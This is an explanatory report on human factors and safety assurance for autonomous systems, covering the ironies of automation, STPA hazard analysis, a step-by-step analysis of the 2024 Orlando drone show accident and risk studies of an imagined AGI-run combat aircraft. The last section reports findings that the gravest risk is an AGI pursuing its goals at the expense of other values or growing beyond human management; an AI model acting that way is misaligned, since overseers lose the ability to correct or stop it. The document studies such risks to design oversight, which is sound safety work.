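# Human Factors and Safety Assurance for AGI and Other Autonomous Systems

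## Control, oversight and hazard analysis: the basic ideas

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people work with technology and the design of systems to fit them. Much of its evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms, but it now also covers machines that make many of their own decisions, such as delivery drones, robotaxis and software that writes other software. Safety assurance is the work of establishing that such a machine is safe enough to use and stays so. Both disciplines are relevant to how operators and the public can keep the power to constrain, correct and stop autonomous systems.

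An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a vehicle's controls. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the range of intellectual tasks a human can. As of October 2026, specialists dispute whether any existing system qualifies. The answer matters less for oversight than one might expect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control through AI far short of superintelligence, and that enough disruption will cause this even if no AI gains control.

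### What control requires

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a definition broad enough to include a schoolteacher. Nancy Leveson gives a narrower account for engineered systems in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). A controller, whether a person or a computer, must meet four conditions: it needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system's state, and a way to observe that state. Timing constrains all of this, because commands take time to arrive, the system takes time to respond, and sensors report only at intervals.

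Suppose a delivery drone loses its radio link halfway to a customer. The operator still has the right to abort the flight, but the abort command can't reach the drone. Effective authority has passed to the response its designers programmed for this situation, which might be to hover, land or fly home.

Feedback is also lost. If the map on the operator's screen keeps showing the last reported position without marking it as old, the operator can't tell that it may be out of date. Feedback was worse in several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, where operators commanded a valve to move and the panel indicated that it had moved when it had not. Leveson explains that the designers had wired the indicator to show that power had reached the valve, not that the valve had moved.

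An operator's understanding of a system can be wrong. The operator may expect a drone to fly home when it loses contact, unaware that somebody has changed the setting and it is hovering over a road. The drone's software can also have outdated information, such as a "home" position recorded from a van that has since driven off. Leveson traces many accidents to such mismatches. For example, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring wrongly believing that the car deck doors were shut.

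A drone that keeps flying at 15 metres a second after losing its link covers 450 metres in the half minute it takes someone to notice a frozen map and telephone a colleague. Old railway signals handled a lost link more safely, because a weight dropped the signal arm to "stop" if its cable broke. A drone in mid-air has no comparable resting position, so something on board has to detect the problem, diagnose it and respond before anyone gets hurt.

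### Supervising a machine

The operator in this example had supervisory control of the drone and never flew it by hand. Under supervisory control, a machine does the task while a person sets goals, watches and steps in when needed.

With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. The drone reaches the garden, sends a picture, and lowers the parcel only after the operator says yes. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts unless a person intervenes, so the drone lowers the parcel while the operator watches. If the operator is distracted for a minute, the first arrangement only delays the parcel, but under the second the operator has in effect agreed to whatever the drone did in that minute. This happens more often as one person watches more vehicles.

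Requiring human approval is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) describes one way this bias may arise. People anchor on the machine's recommendation and only then gather information for or against it, which biases their search towards confirmation. For example, an operator who reads "landing area clear" before looking at the picture may look mainly for signs that the area is clear.

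Anchoring means the person's check is not independent of the software's, so multiplying their error rates can underestimate how often both fail. Suppose the drone's software misses a child in the garden one time in a hundred, and a person examining the same pictures alone would also miss one in a hundred. If the two checks were independent, both would fail one time in ten thousand. With anchoring, the true figure could be much closer to one in a hundred.

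### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the supervisor's job is harder than it looks, using mainly process plants and some examples from the flight deck. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators therefore get the hardest cases, often with little thought given to how to support them. In practice, they have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

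Taking over control requires manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. But physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching screens may handle the plant like a novice. A takeover also usually means that something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

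Taking over also requires knowledge, which people retrieve easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need short-term knowledge of what the process is doing. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but a supervisor who has just been summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

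Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Mackworth's vigilance experiments showed that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Good automation can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too severe.

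Better screens will not remove a more basic difficulty. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

As remedies, she proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift or, failing that, practise on simulators. Their training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the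 greatest spending on operator training.

Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own, and some of her evidence is anecdotal. At one plant, for example, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual. But her core argument does not require much evidence, because it depends on two premises that are hard to deny, that unused skills fade and that operators have to take over at bad moments.

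### What AI adds

Forty years later, Endsley considered Bainbridge's argument largely confirmed and extended it to AI. She had already described the general problem as an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. She cites in support Gawron's count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing.

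She then names five ironies of AI. One is that AI is still not very intelligent, which she illustrates with the ChatGPT of early 2023 and the machine vision of the time. This is now the most dated of the five. The other four get worse as the technology improves, so progress since 2023 is no reason to drop them.

People find more intelligent and adaptive systems harder to understand. Machine learning doesn't produce rules that users can read, so they learn how a system works from experience, and then the system changes, perhaps without their noticing. More capable AI also makes people less likely to compensate for its faults, because they lose track of when they are poorly informed. Endsley cites Nordhoff and colleagues' survey of Tesla drivers, in which 46% believed that the Autopilot driver-assistance system improved their awareness of the situation, while 45% reported increased complacency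 and 15% reported mind-wandering and fatigued driving. Self-reports are a limited measure of attention, though unreliable self-assessment is the problem Endsley describes.

The two remaining ironies concern trust. The more obscure a system is, the less able its users are to find its limitations and biases, or to tell when they should not use it at all. It is also harder to judge how far to believe a system that communicates more naturally, because fluent prose reads the same whether or not it is accurate.

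Automation may still be worthwhile even if the conundrum holds. The conundrum concerns how ready the overseer is, and a system that rarely needs its overseer may cause fewer accidents in total. Endsley cites the psychologist Chris Wickens for what he calls the lumberjack effect, in which automation can improve performance in routine situations but make the outcome more catastrophic in unusual ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the rare failure can be, and we can't determine that from a general theory of oversight.

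There is less disagreement about the minimum an overseer should be able to see. *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a position statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the profession's largest association, asks the US Congress to prohibit AI in defence, aviation and other critical fields unless it meets a list of conditions. These include showing people the system's current mode, its goals, how well it is performing, what it is about to do, and whether it can cope with the situation ahead. The last is the most demanding, since the system would have to recognise the limits of its own competence.

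### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The weak point discussed so far has been the person, but for much of the twentieth century safety engineers looked mainly at the parts. In this older view, an accident is a chain of failures, each causing the next. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a tank: moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. To prevent the accident, engineers break the chain, for example with stronger metal or a barrier around the tank.

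Two classic methods rest on this view. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part can fail and works forward to the consequences. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from the accident and works back to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. When an accident requires two failures together, their probabilities multiply, so if each of two pumps fails once in a thousand flights, both fail on the same flight once in a million.

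The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently, the same assumption that was wrong for the operator and the drone's software. According to Leveson and Thomas, parts must also behave the same in the system as they do alone, and there must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions. These assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical systems, but they can be badly wrong for newer ones. A manufacturer of lithium-ion aircraft batteries calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

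Some accidents involve no failure to count. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) recounts one at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. The computer did this when a signal indicated low oil in a gearbox. But it had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

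Every part, including the software, worked as specified, so more reliable versions of the same parts would produce the same result. A fault tree that includes "software fails" would not help either, because the software did what its developers intended.

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as failures of control. In STAMP, safety is a property of the whole system in its environment, and it depends on people or technology enforcing constraints on how the parts interact. At the reactor, the constraint was that enough cooling water must flow whenever there is catalyst to cool. The rule to freeze the controls violated this constraint in a situation that the people who wrote the rule had not considered. Component failure is one of several ways to lose control. Controllers include managers and regulators as well as operators and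 computers. Managers and regulators issue instructions and receive reports, and their understanding of the system can be just as wrong as that of other controllers.

The hazard analysis built on this model is STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis). Its four steps are to identify the losses to be prevented, map who controls what, identify the commands that could cause harm, and work out why someone might give those commands. How much better it is than the older methods remains unclear. Leveson and Thomas, who teach the method, wrote that in every comparison it found all the scenarios the older techniques found and many more. Leveson (2026) is more cautious in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writing that very few scientific comparisons exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. Her best evidence is a study by Jamal and colleagues of a single fertiliser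 plant, where an experienced team using an older method, HAZOP, produced 436 recommended actions but missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

### The safety case

In many industries, whoever decides whether a system may operate reads a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use matters because a drone that is safe over farmland may not be safe over a school.

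Hazard analysis identifies the claims a safety case has to support. In Leveson and Thomas's method, analysts link each hazard (a state of the system that can lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions) to the losses it could cause, and each safety constraint to a hazard. For the delivery drone, the loss might be an injury to someone on the ground, and the hazard might be that the drone comes too close to people. One constraint would be that the drone keeps its distance even without a radio link. The evidence could include test flights in which engineers deliberately cut the link. A reader can then see which constraints lack evidence.

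A safety case is weaker when the people writing it start from the conclusion that the system is safe. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the Haddon-Cave report found that the assurance work had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe rather than looking for what might make it unsafe. Leveson thinks this is typical of assurance done late, when a serious finding would mean an expensive redesign that everyone involved would prefer to avoid. She wants hazard analysis to begin before there is a detailed design to defend.

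Even an honest argument can go out of date. At Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, designers and operators believed that a runaway reaction was impossible, because tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactors. The composition of the catalyst changed over the years, and nobody repeated the tests. During a restart in 2014, the catalyst reacted with the ethylbenzene and a reactor exploded. Leveson proposes writing down the assumptions behind the hazard analysis and checking them regularly while the plant runs. At Moerdijk, that would have meant checking whether the catalyst still had the composition that was tested.

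## The 2024 Orlando drone show accident, analysed step by step

On 21 December 2024, 500 small drones were set up on a peninsula in Lake Eola, in downtown Orlando, Florida, for a holiday light show. Soon after takeoff, some of them collided, and one flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, traced the collisions to settings the crew had got wrong before takeoff. Because the cause was wrong settings rather than a broken part, the flight is a good example for learning STPA, the four-step hazard analysis introduced above.

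### What happened

Sky Elements, a Texas company, flew the show with the Uvify IFO, a four-propeller drone about 27 centimetres across that weighs just under a kilogram. One remote pilot was in command of the whole fleet. Part 107, the US rule for small drones, normally limits a pilot to one aircraft at a time, so Sky Elements flew under a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Thousands of people were watching, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*. The sky was clear and the wind was light.

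The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (January 2025) gives the fullest account of the crew's preparations. The crew ran the preflight checks, confirmed that the software matched on all the show computers, and laid out the drones in a grid. About five drones failed to accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi access points and had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before showtime, then rebooted the entire fleet. After the reboot, all but two drones showed green. The crew removed those two, armed the rest and started the countdown.

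The drones did not rise in even layers as they should have. As they lit up and moved to the first picture, they collided and many fell. Investigators found that the file with the final flight paths had never been sent to the drones and that the centre of the show was misaligned.

The final report, released in September 2026, included further measurements. According to *NTSB* (2026), an account of that report by the local radio station WDBO, the show's centre was about 5 metres from its correct position, which led the software to assign drones to the wrong flight paths. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, as the preliminary report had already stated. A rotation of 7 degrees moves a point 100 metres from the pivot by about 12 metres, so a small error in the entered heading causes a large position error at the edge of the show. The misalignment brought the flight area about 18 metres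 closer to the spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the new position. If the other two were the pair that the crew had removed, this did no harm; otherwise, two drones flew with different coordinates from the rest.

The geofence, a virtual boundary meant to contain the drones, was also set incorrectly. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had cut its buffer from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value. The buffer seems to have set how far a drone could stray beyond the planned show area before the fence took effect, so the old, larger value left the fence nearer the audience.

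FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) gives the flight data for the drone that struck the boy. It climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly, registered an impact and came down, reaching 106 kilometres an hour before it crossed the geofence. It was travelling at about 72 kilometres an hour when it hit him. At that speed, a drone of this weight has roughly as much energy as a one-kilogram weight dropped from 20 metres. The broadcaster reports that 43 drones went out of control. The NTSB's preliminary tally is 48: about 42 that the company recovered, one that the police picked up and five presumed to be in the lake.

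In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cites one error, the pilot's failure to centre the show over where the drones stood. According to WDBO, investigators also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings.

The following analysis is the author's own illustration and does not come from the NTSB. It has the benefit of hindsight, because a wrong heading is easy to think of as a possible error once it is known that the heading was wrong.

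### Step 1: losses and hazards

STPA begins with the outcomes that the people involved will not accept. Three are enough for this show:

- L1: somebody is hurt or killed.
- L2: drones or other property suffer damage.
- L3: the audience does not get its show.

The analysis includes L3, even though it looks trivial beside L1, because listing only injuries would leave out a pressure that mattered on the night. With five minutes to go and a crowd waiting, every further check made L1 less likely but L3 more likely.

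Next come the hazards. Two drones that fly too close together over an empty lake may cost nothing. With people on the shore, the wreckage can kill. The show has at least two hazards:

- H1: a drone is flying where it could reach people if it lost control (L1).
- H2: two drones are closer together than the safe minimum (L1, L2, L3).

The two hazards deliberately leave out causes, such as a mistake or a broken part, which come in the fourth step. An analyst who writes "the pilot enters the wrong heading" at this stage will fix the heading and may never ask what else could bring drones close to the crowd.

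Each hazard then becomes a constraint. For H1, a drone that loses control at any point in the show must come down before it reaches the audience. Without air resistance, a drone at 42 metres takes about 2.9 seconds to fall, and if it was moving sideways at 10 metres a second, it lands 29 metres away. Compared with that distance, the four-metre difference between the old and new fence settings is small, but the 18-metre misalignment is substantial. The fence also holds only a drone that can still steer, so the distance between the fence and the crowd must be large enough for a falling drone to land short of the audience.

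### Step 2: the control structure

The second step is to map which parts of the system command which others, and what feedback they get back. Engineers usually draw the parts as boxes, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback.

The FAA is at the top. It writes the rules, and it grants and can suspend conditional waivers. It receives applications before a company starts flying and reports after an accident. FAA officials cannot see the settings on the laptop used on a given evening.

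Sky Elements sets standards, such as the 1-metre fence, trains its pilots and sends them to shows. It received very little information back before a launch. Without an independent check of the settings, the company had no routine way to learn whether its new fence value had reached the laptop in Orlando, and it could easily have believed that practice had changed along with the standard.

The pilot controls the ground software by entering the centre, heading and fence and by commanding the launch or pause. He receives status indicators and telemetry (position and condition data sent by radio), and he can also see the drones directly. The ground software sends flight paths and commands to the drones and receives their status. Each drone's onboard computer controls its motors and reads its sensors.

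The feedback to the pilot is the weak link in this map. Everything showed green on 498 aircraft while the show's centre was 5 metres out of place. Green evidently indicated only that a drone was ready to fly, not whether the show was in the right position. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island had the same defect. Before launch, the pilot had a wrong mental model of the show, and nothing on his screen gave him reason to doubt it.

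### Step 3: unsafe control actions

Next, the analyst asks how each command on the map could cause a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities. A controller may fail to give a needed command, or may give one that is unsafe in the circumstances. The command may come too early, too late or in the wrong order. A command that takes time to carry out may also stop too soon or go on too long. The table applies these possibilities to "launch" and to "abort", which here means pausing the show or bringing the drones down early.

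| | Launch | Abort |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No hazard: the drones stay on the ground | The pilot lets the show run on after the drones have left the ground out of position (H1, H2) |
| Given when unsafe | The pilot launches while the centre or heading in the software does not match the grid on the ground (H1, H2) | The pilot stops the show when the drones' routes down cross each other or pass over people (H1, H2) |
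| Mistimed or out of order | The pilot launches before every drone has its final flight path (H2) | The pilot stops the show only after drones have begun to collide (H1, H2) |
| Too short or too long | The software halts the takeoff partway, leaving some layers in the path of others (H2) | The software ends the abort before every drone has landed, and some resume their routes (H1, H2) |

Every entry includes the circumstances because "launch" is not unsafe in itself, and because engineers can act on the circumstances later. For example, a launch is unsafe when the software does not match the grid, so something has to compare the two.

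One cell, where the pilot never launches, contains no hazards. The audience goes home disappointed (L3), but nobody gets hurt. The crew therefore had a completely safe option before takeoff, and its only downside was lost time. The abort column has no hazard-free cell because, once the drones are in the air, both stopping the show and letting it continue can cause collisions.

The pilot faced this choice. He told investigators that he watched the remaining drones by eye and on his screen and judged it safest to let the show continue, given the steps needed to pause it, the difficulty of recovering aircraft in the air, and their flight paths. The rest of the fleet finished and landed without further incident. He may well have been right. The table points to an earlier problem in the design, which gave him no abort he could trust when he needed one.

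### Step 4: loss scenarios and requirements

In the last step, the analyst explains how each unsafe action could happen. Leveson and Thomas ask why a controller would give an unsafe command, and why a safe command might not have its intended effect. Each of the two scenarios below starts from an entry in the table.

*The pilot launches a misaligned show.* He enters the show's centre and heading by hand and believes they are right. A few drones then fail to accept the launch data, and he spends the last minutes before launch on Wi-Fi and a reboot. The screen then turns green, which appears to confirm that the trouble is over. Nobody else checks the settings. According to FOX 35 Orlando, the pilot, who had worked about 300 shows in three years, later said that "another 5–10 minutes of pushback" and one more run through his checklist might have made the difference.

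Three requirements follow. The ground software must compare each drone's measured position with the start of its flight path, and block the launch if they differ by more than a set tolerance. After a reboot or a change of settings, the crew must repeat the whole checklist, even if the show starts late. A second qualified person must work out the centre and heading from the ground before seeing what the pilot entered, because someone who only reads the pilot's numbers off the same screen is likely to be anchored by them and agree.

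The software requirement depends on accurate position data, which is an assumption to write down and test. If the sensors can be wrong by several metres, the software will miss a 5-metre offset or raise so many false alarms that crews learn to override them.

*The pilot's abort comes too late.* He sees at liftoff that the layers are uneven, but pausing takes several steps, and meanwhile the drones automatically move to their first picture. After they collide, the damaged drones can't respond to any command, so even a perfect abort would no longer protect the people underneath.

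A very similar accident had happened seventeen months earlier in Melbourne, when a company launched 500 drones over the harbour at Docklands and lost more than 400. Shortly after launch, the pilot noticed, both by eye and on his screen, that multiple drones were out of position. The drones still began moving automatically to the show area, and the errors became more severe on the way. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) drew lessons about checklists and about knowing what the system can do, but it was published seven months after the Orlando accident, too late for Sky Elements to use.

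Both accidents suggest adding a hold point after liftoff, where the drones must hover until the software confirms that each one is in its place, and land if the software can't confirm it. Because some paths in Orlando crossed during takeoff, the hold would have to come within the first few metres of the climb. The pilot must also be able to abort with a single action that engineers have tested at every stage of the show. The company must set the distance to the audience on the assumption that a drone could ignore all commands, using a calculation like the one in Step 1 but with realistic air resistance and speeds.

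Sky Elements told FOX 35 Orlando that since the accident it has required two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent verification of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. These changes address the misaligned launch well, and the larger zones help protect people from falling drones. None of them gives the pilot a better way to abort or keeps the drones from moving off automatically. The company also said that its procedures "were not followed that night". That is true of the fence setting, but no procedure required the independent check that would have caught the error.

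Working in this order lets a reader trace each requirement back to the harm it is meant to prevent. The hold point exists because of a late abort, which matters because of H1 and H2, which matter because somebody could be hurt. If someone later proposes dropping the hold point to save battery power, the company can see what it would be giving up.

### When several people share control

Requiring two pilots solves one problem but raises the question of whether the second pilot can stop a launch or only advise against it. This would matter if, two minutes before showtime, the second pilot read a different heading from the first. Soon after the accident, Sky Elements proposed that a chief pilot or second in command verify the preparations on call. Under that arrangement, it would also matter whether a missing reply meant "go" or "wait".

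An ordinary control structure shows who commands whom better than it shows how people on the same level work together. STPA-Coordination, an extension that originated in K. E. Johnson's 2017 MIT dissertation, is meant to show the latter. It adds nine elements of coordination to the analysis, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions under each.

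Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, tried it on a five-day course for military drone operators at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The course had a day and a half in the classroom, a day on a simulator and two and a half days of real flying. Operators took turns in two roles. The mission operator gave the drones their tasks and watched what they found, while the vehicle operator handled launch, landing and batteries. Each team managed up to three drones, which is few for a swarm.

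The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. They based their analysis on a session on 1 February 2024, which the operators flew in poor visibility under low cloud. High gusts had interrupted another session that day.

They found that operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, especially when the two were swapping roles. Tasks started late as a result. Alerts such as "new detection" worked, but they were sometimes so frequent that operators missed cues or reacted slowly. The drones' fallback procedures performed reliably when a link dropped or a battery ran low, but operators were still unsure which sensor the system would favour and whether a drone would continue its task. The proposed remedies include an interface that shows who has authority over what, filtering of alerts, and training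 scenarios in which conditions change.

The confusion over orders is the most useful of these findings because it can happen even when each operator does the job correctly as they understand it. Two pilots at a drone show could have the same problem if one said "the heading looks off" as a warning and the other took it as only a remark.

The study is much weaker as evidence about the method. Stensrud and colleagues say that STPA-Coordination achieved a completeness that ad hoc methods could not, but they report no ad hoc analysis of the same sessions. They also say that the resulting constraints and training directly improved how well people and drones worked together, but they report no measurements from before and after. Many instructors who had watched the course would probably have noticed the overload and the role confusion. The method may add a reason to look for the other seven or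 eight kinds of problem.

### Does STPA find what other methods miss?

The Orlando example can't show whether STPA finds hazards better than older methods do, because we already knew what had gone wrong. A competent team using an older method could also have asked what happens if the pilot enters the wrong centre. A proper test would compare teams using STPA with teams using other methods, on hazards that nobody has pointed out yet.

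Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds more than the older methods. Their evidence includes comparisons in which a real accident had happened, the analysts did not know about it, and only STPA found its cause. This is the right kind of test, though Leveson's later caution about the published comparisons still applies.

The number of items on a team's list is also a less useful measure of its analysis than whether the team found the thing that went wrong. The table above contains seven unsafe control actions. An analyst could reach twenty without thinking of anything new by splitting "centre or heading" into two entries, adding the fence, and treating each layer of drones separately. The HAZOP team at the fertiliser plant had a very long list, and the valve problem was not on it.

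In *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, Montes (2016), a US Air Force officer, applied STPA to a flight test, a setting close to this one. He compared the result with the safety plan that the usual procedure produces and surveyed professional testers about how useful they found the method. Flight testing is a sensible place to try STPA because it is where real operators first use a new design. However, Montes both extended the method and ran the comparison, with Leveson as his supervisor, and testers' opinions are better evidence of the method's usefulness than of its ability to find hazards. He also thought that STPA needed more guidance on how people contribute to accidents, and human contributions were most of the problem in Orlando.

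In a pilot at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If part-time means half-time, this was five months of one person's work, which costs little compared with four major incidents at a company of that size. However, whether the repairs would have prevented the incidents is a judgement, and people make such judgements more confidently when they know which incidents took place. We also don't know what two equally good engineers would have found in the same five months with another method, or by looking for problems without a set method.

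**Cost.** Leveson and Thomas maintain that STPA takes less time and money than the older techniques. The Google figures fit that, at least for a first trial. A drone show company with a few crews may not have anyone to spare for months, but its system is also far smaller than Google's. The four steps above, at this level of detail, are perhaps a few days' work for a pilot, a software engineer and someone who knows the method. Acting on the results is the expensive part, since adding a hold point means changing software that the company may have bought from somebody else.

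**Dependence on the analyst.** The analyst can use the four types of unsafe action as prompts, but still has to think of the circumstances in which each could occur. An analyst who had never watched a crew prepare a show would be unlikely to think of an update that reaches only 498 of 500 drones, so two teams could produce quite different tables for the same show. Every method that relies on imagination, including HAZOP and FMEA, shares this limitation. Involving operators in the analysis helps, and so does the written trail from requirement to loss, because an outsider can use it to spot a missing row.

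STPA produces scenarios and requirements, but it doesn't assign probabilities or any other numbers to them. It therefore doesn't help a company that can afford only three of six safeguards choose among them, or give a regulator an estimate of the risk when deciding whether a show is safe enough. Defenders of STPA reply that numbers for software and human error are mostly guesses, and the failed estimate for the lithium-ion aircraft batteries gives them some support.

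Even if all of the Orlando pilot's roughly 300 earlier shows had gone well, they would have proved little about the risk of a serious accident. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the upper 95% limit on the accident rate after *n* uneventful trials is about 3/*n*, so his record would have been compatible with a serious accident in one show out of a hundred. That rate is far too high for flights near a crowd, and no pilot could fly enough shows in a career to demonstrate an acceptably low one. Smaller slips are easier to count because they happen more often. If Sky Elements recorded how often its new second check catches a wrong setting, it would soon know how much it depends on that check. STPA identifies which slips are worth counting, and STPA and statistics work better together than their advocates sometimes suggest.

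The most important objection is that few blind comparisons have tested STPA against other methods. Researchers could collect the design documents of a dozen systems that later had accidents, remove anything that hints at the outcome, and give them to teams with equal training and equal hours, some using STPA and others using HAZOP or FMEA. Judges who did not know which method each team had used would then score whether the team had found the real accident and how many of its other warnings were worth acting on. Until someone does this on a reasonable scale, the case for STPA rests mainly on its fit with accidents like Orlando's, where the aircraft were ready to fly but the show was in the wrong place. That fit is a good reason to use STPA alongside other methods on systems that involve a lot of software and people.

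## An imagined combat aircraft run by AGI

The Orlando analysis worked back from an accident. Paul Salmon, a human factors professor at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, and his colleagues instead analysed a system that nobody has built, an uncrewed combat aircraft run by AGI, to find its risks while there is still time to design against them.

An earlier paper, *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2021), surveyed how fifteen categories of human factors method could contribute to the design of Prometheus, a fictional AGI invented by the physicist Max Tegmark. It concluded that all fifteen could help, although some methods would need extending. Researchers are likely to reach that conclusion about their own discipline, so applying some of the methods was a better test.

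Three papers analyse the aircraft. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) uses a method called Broken Nodes. *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of three methods. The journal article, *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024), combines Broken Nodes with a method called Broken Links. A companion study applies Broken Links to an AGI that manages road traffic. The same eight people wrote all four papers, so agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation.

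### The aircraft and the people around it

The team calls its subject an "envisioned world", a future system that analysts describe in enough detail to study as if it existed. This sociotechnical system includes the aircraft and the people, organisations and rules around it. Unlike today's armed drones, the aircraft is run by an AGI that could learn, improve itself and take on tasks that nobody designed it for.

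This example was invented for this report to make the methods easier to follow, and its details do not come from the studies. A combat aircraft run by AGI escorts a supply convoy through a district where civilians live. A commander sets the mission and decides what the aircraft may attack. A controller at a ground station watches the flight and can call the aircraft back, and a maintenance crew loads its weapons and software. All of them depend on the aircraft for most of what they know about the flight.

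### Broken Nodes

The full name of this method is Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes. Analysts first map the system on five levels. *Sports Organizations as Complex Systems*, a study of an elite netball organisation, sets out these levels. The top level contains the purposes of the whole system. The levels below it contain, in order, the values by which people judge progress, the general functions that serve the purposes, what the equipment can do, and the equipment itself. Lines join each item, or node, to the items on the next level down that make it possible. For example, the aircraft protects the convoy partly by finding threats, and it can find them because it carries a radar that detects moving vehicles.

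The analysts then "break" the nodes one at a time, asking what would happen if each one failed or if the system pursued it too far.

| Node | If it fails | If the aircraft pursues it too far |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the convoy (purpose) | Attackers reach the trucks | The aircraft attacks vehicles that only might be hostile |
| Avoid harming civilians (value) | The aircraft takes the quickest shot, whoever is nearby | The aircraft holds its fire while attackers close in |
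| Keep the controller informed (function) | The controller cannot tell when to call the aircraft back | Messages arrive faster than the controller can read them |

In the middle column, something has stopped working, so a team using an older method such as FMEA would ask much the same questions as those behind that column. In the right-hand column, the aircraft still finds vehicles and hits what it aims at, and the harm comes from how it trades one node against the others.

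In their 2022 paper, Salmon and colleagues mainly concluded that the most critical risks arise when the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or when it becomes so intelligent that people can no longer manage it. Poor performance was a less critical risk. Using three methods, Read and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

### Broken Links

The other method starts from communication. It is based on Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which describes a system as three networks. The task network shows how tasks depend on or influence one another. The social network shows which agents (people, organisations or machines) communicate with each other. The information network shows what the agents need to know and how those pieces of information relate.

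*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023), the road-traffic study, explains how to use these networks to search for risks. For every link between two tasks or two agents, analysts list the information that should pass along it. They then remove each item in turn and write down what could happen without it.

Suppose the convoy's commander learns that families have moved into a farm beside the road and puts the farm off limits. The order goes to the controller, who relays it to the aircraft. If the link from the controller to the aircraft breaks, the aircraft can still attack the farm while the commander believes the order is in force. If the link carrying the aircraft's plans back to the controller also breaks, nobody on the ground can catch the mistake before the attack.

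STPA would probably find this problem too, as a command that never arrives and missing feedback. Broken Links gives more attention to agents who have no authority over each other but still need each other's information, such as two pilots sharing airspace. But it considers only communication failures in which the information does not arrive.

### An AGI that runs the roads

In the road study, McLean and colleagues imagined a government-owned AGI called MILTON that manages the road transport system of one Australian state in about 2050. It controls automated vehicles, road signs, surveillance systems and other infrastructure, but people still drive some cars themselves. Its stated goals are safety, efficiency, a better environment and a sound economy. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors MILTON, and police, drivers, insurers, vehicle manufacturers and others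 exchange information with it.

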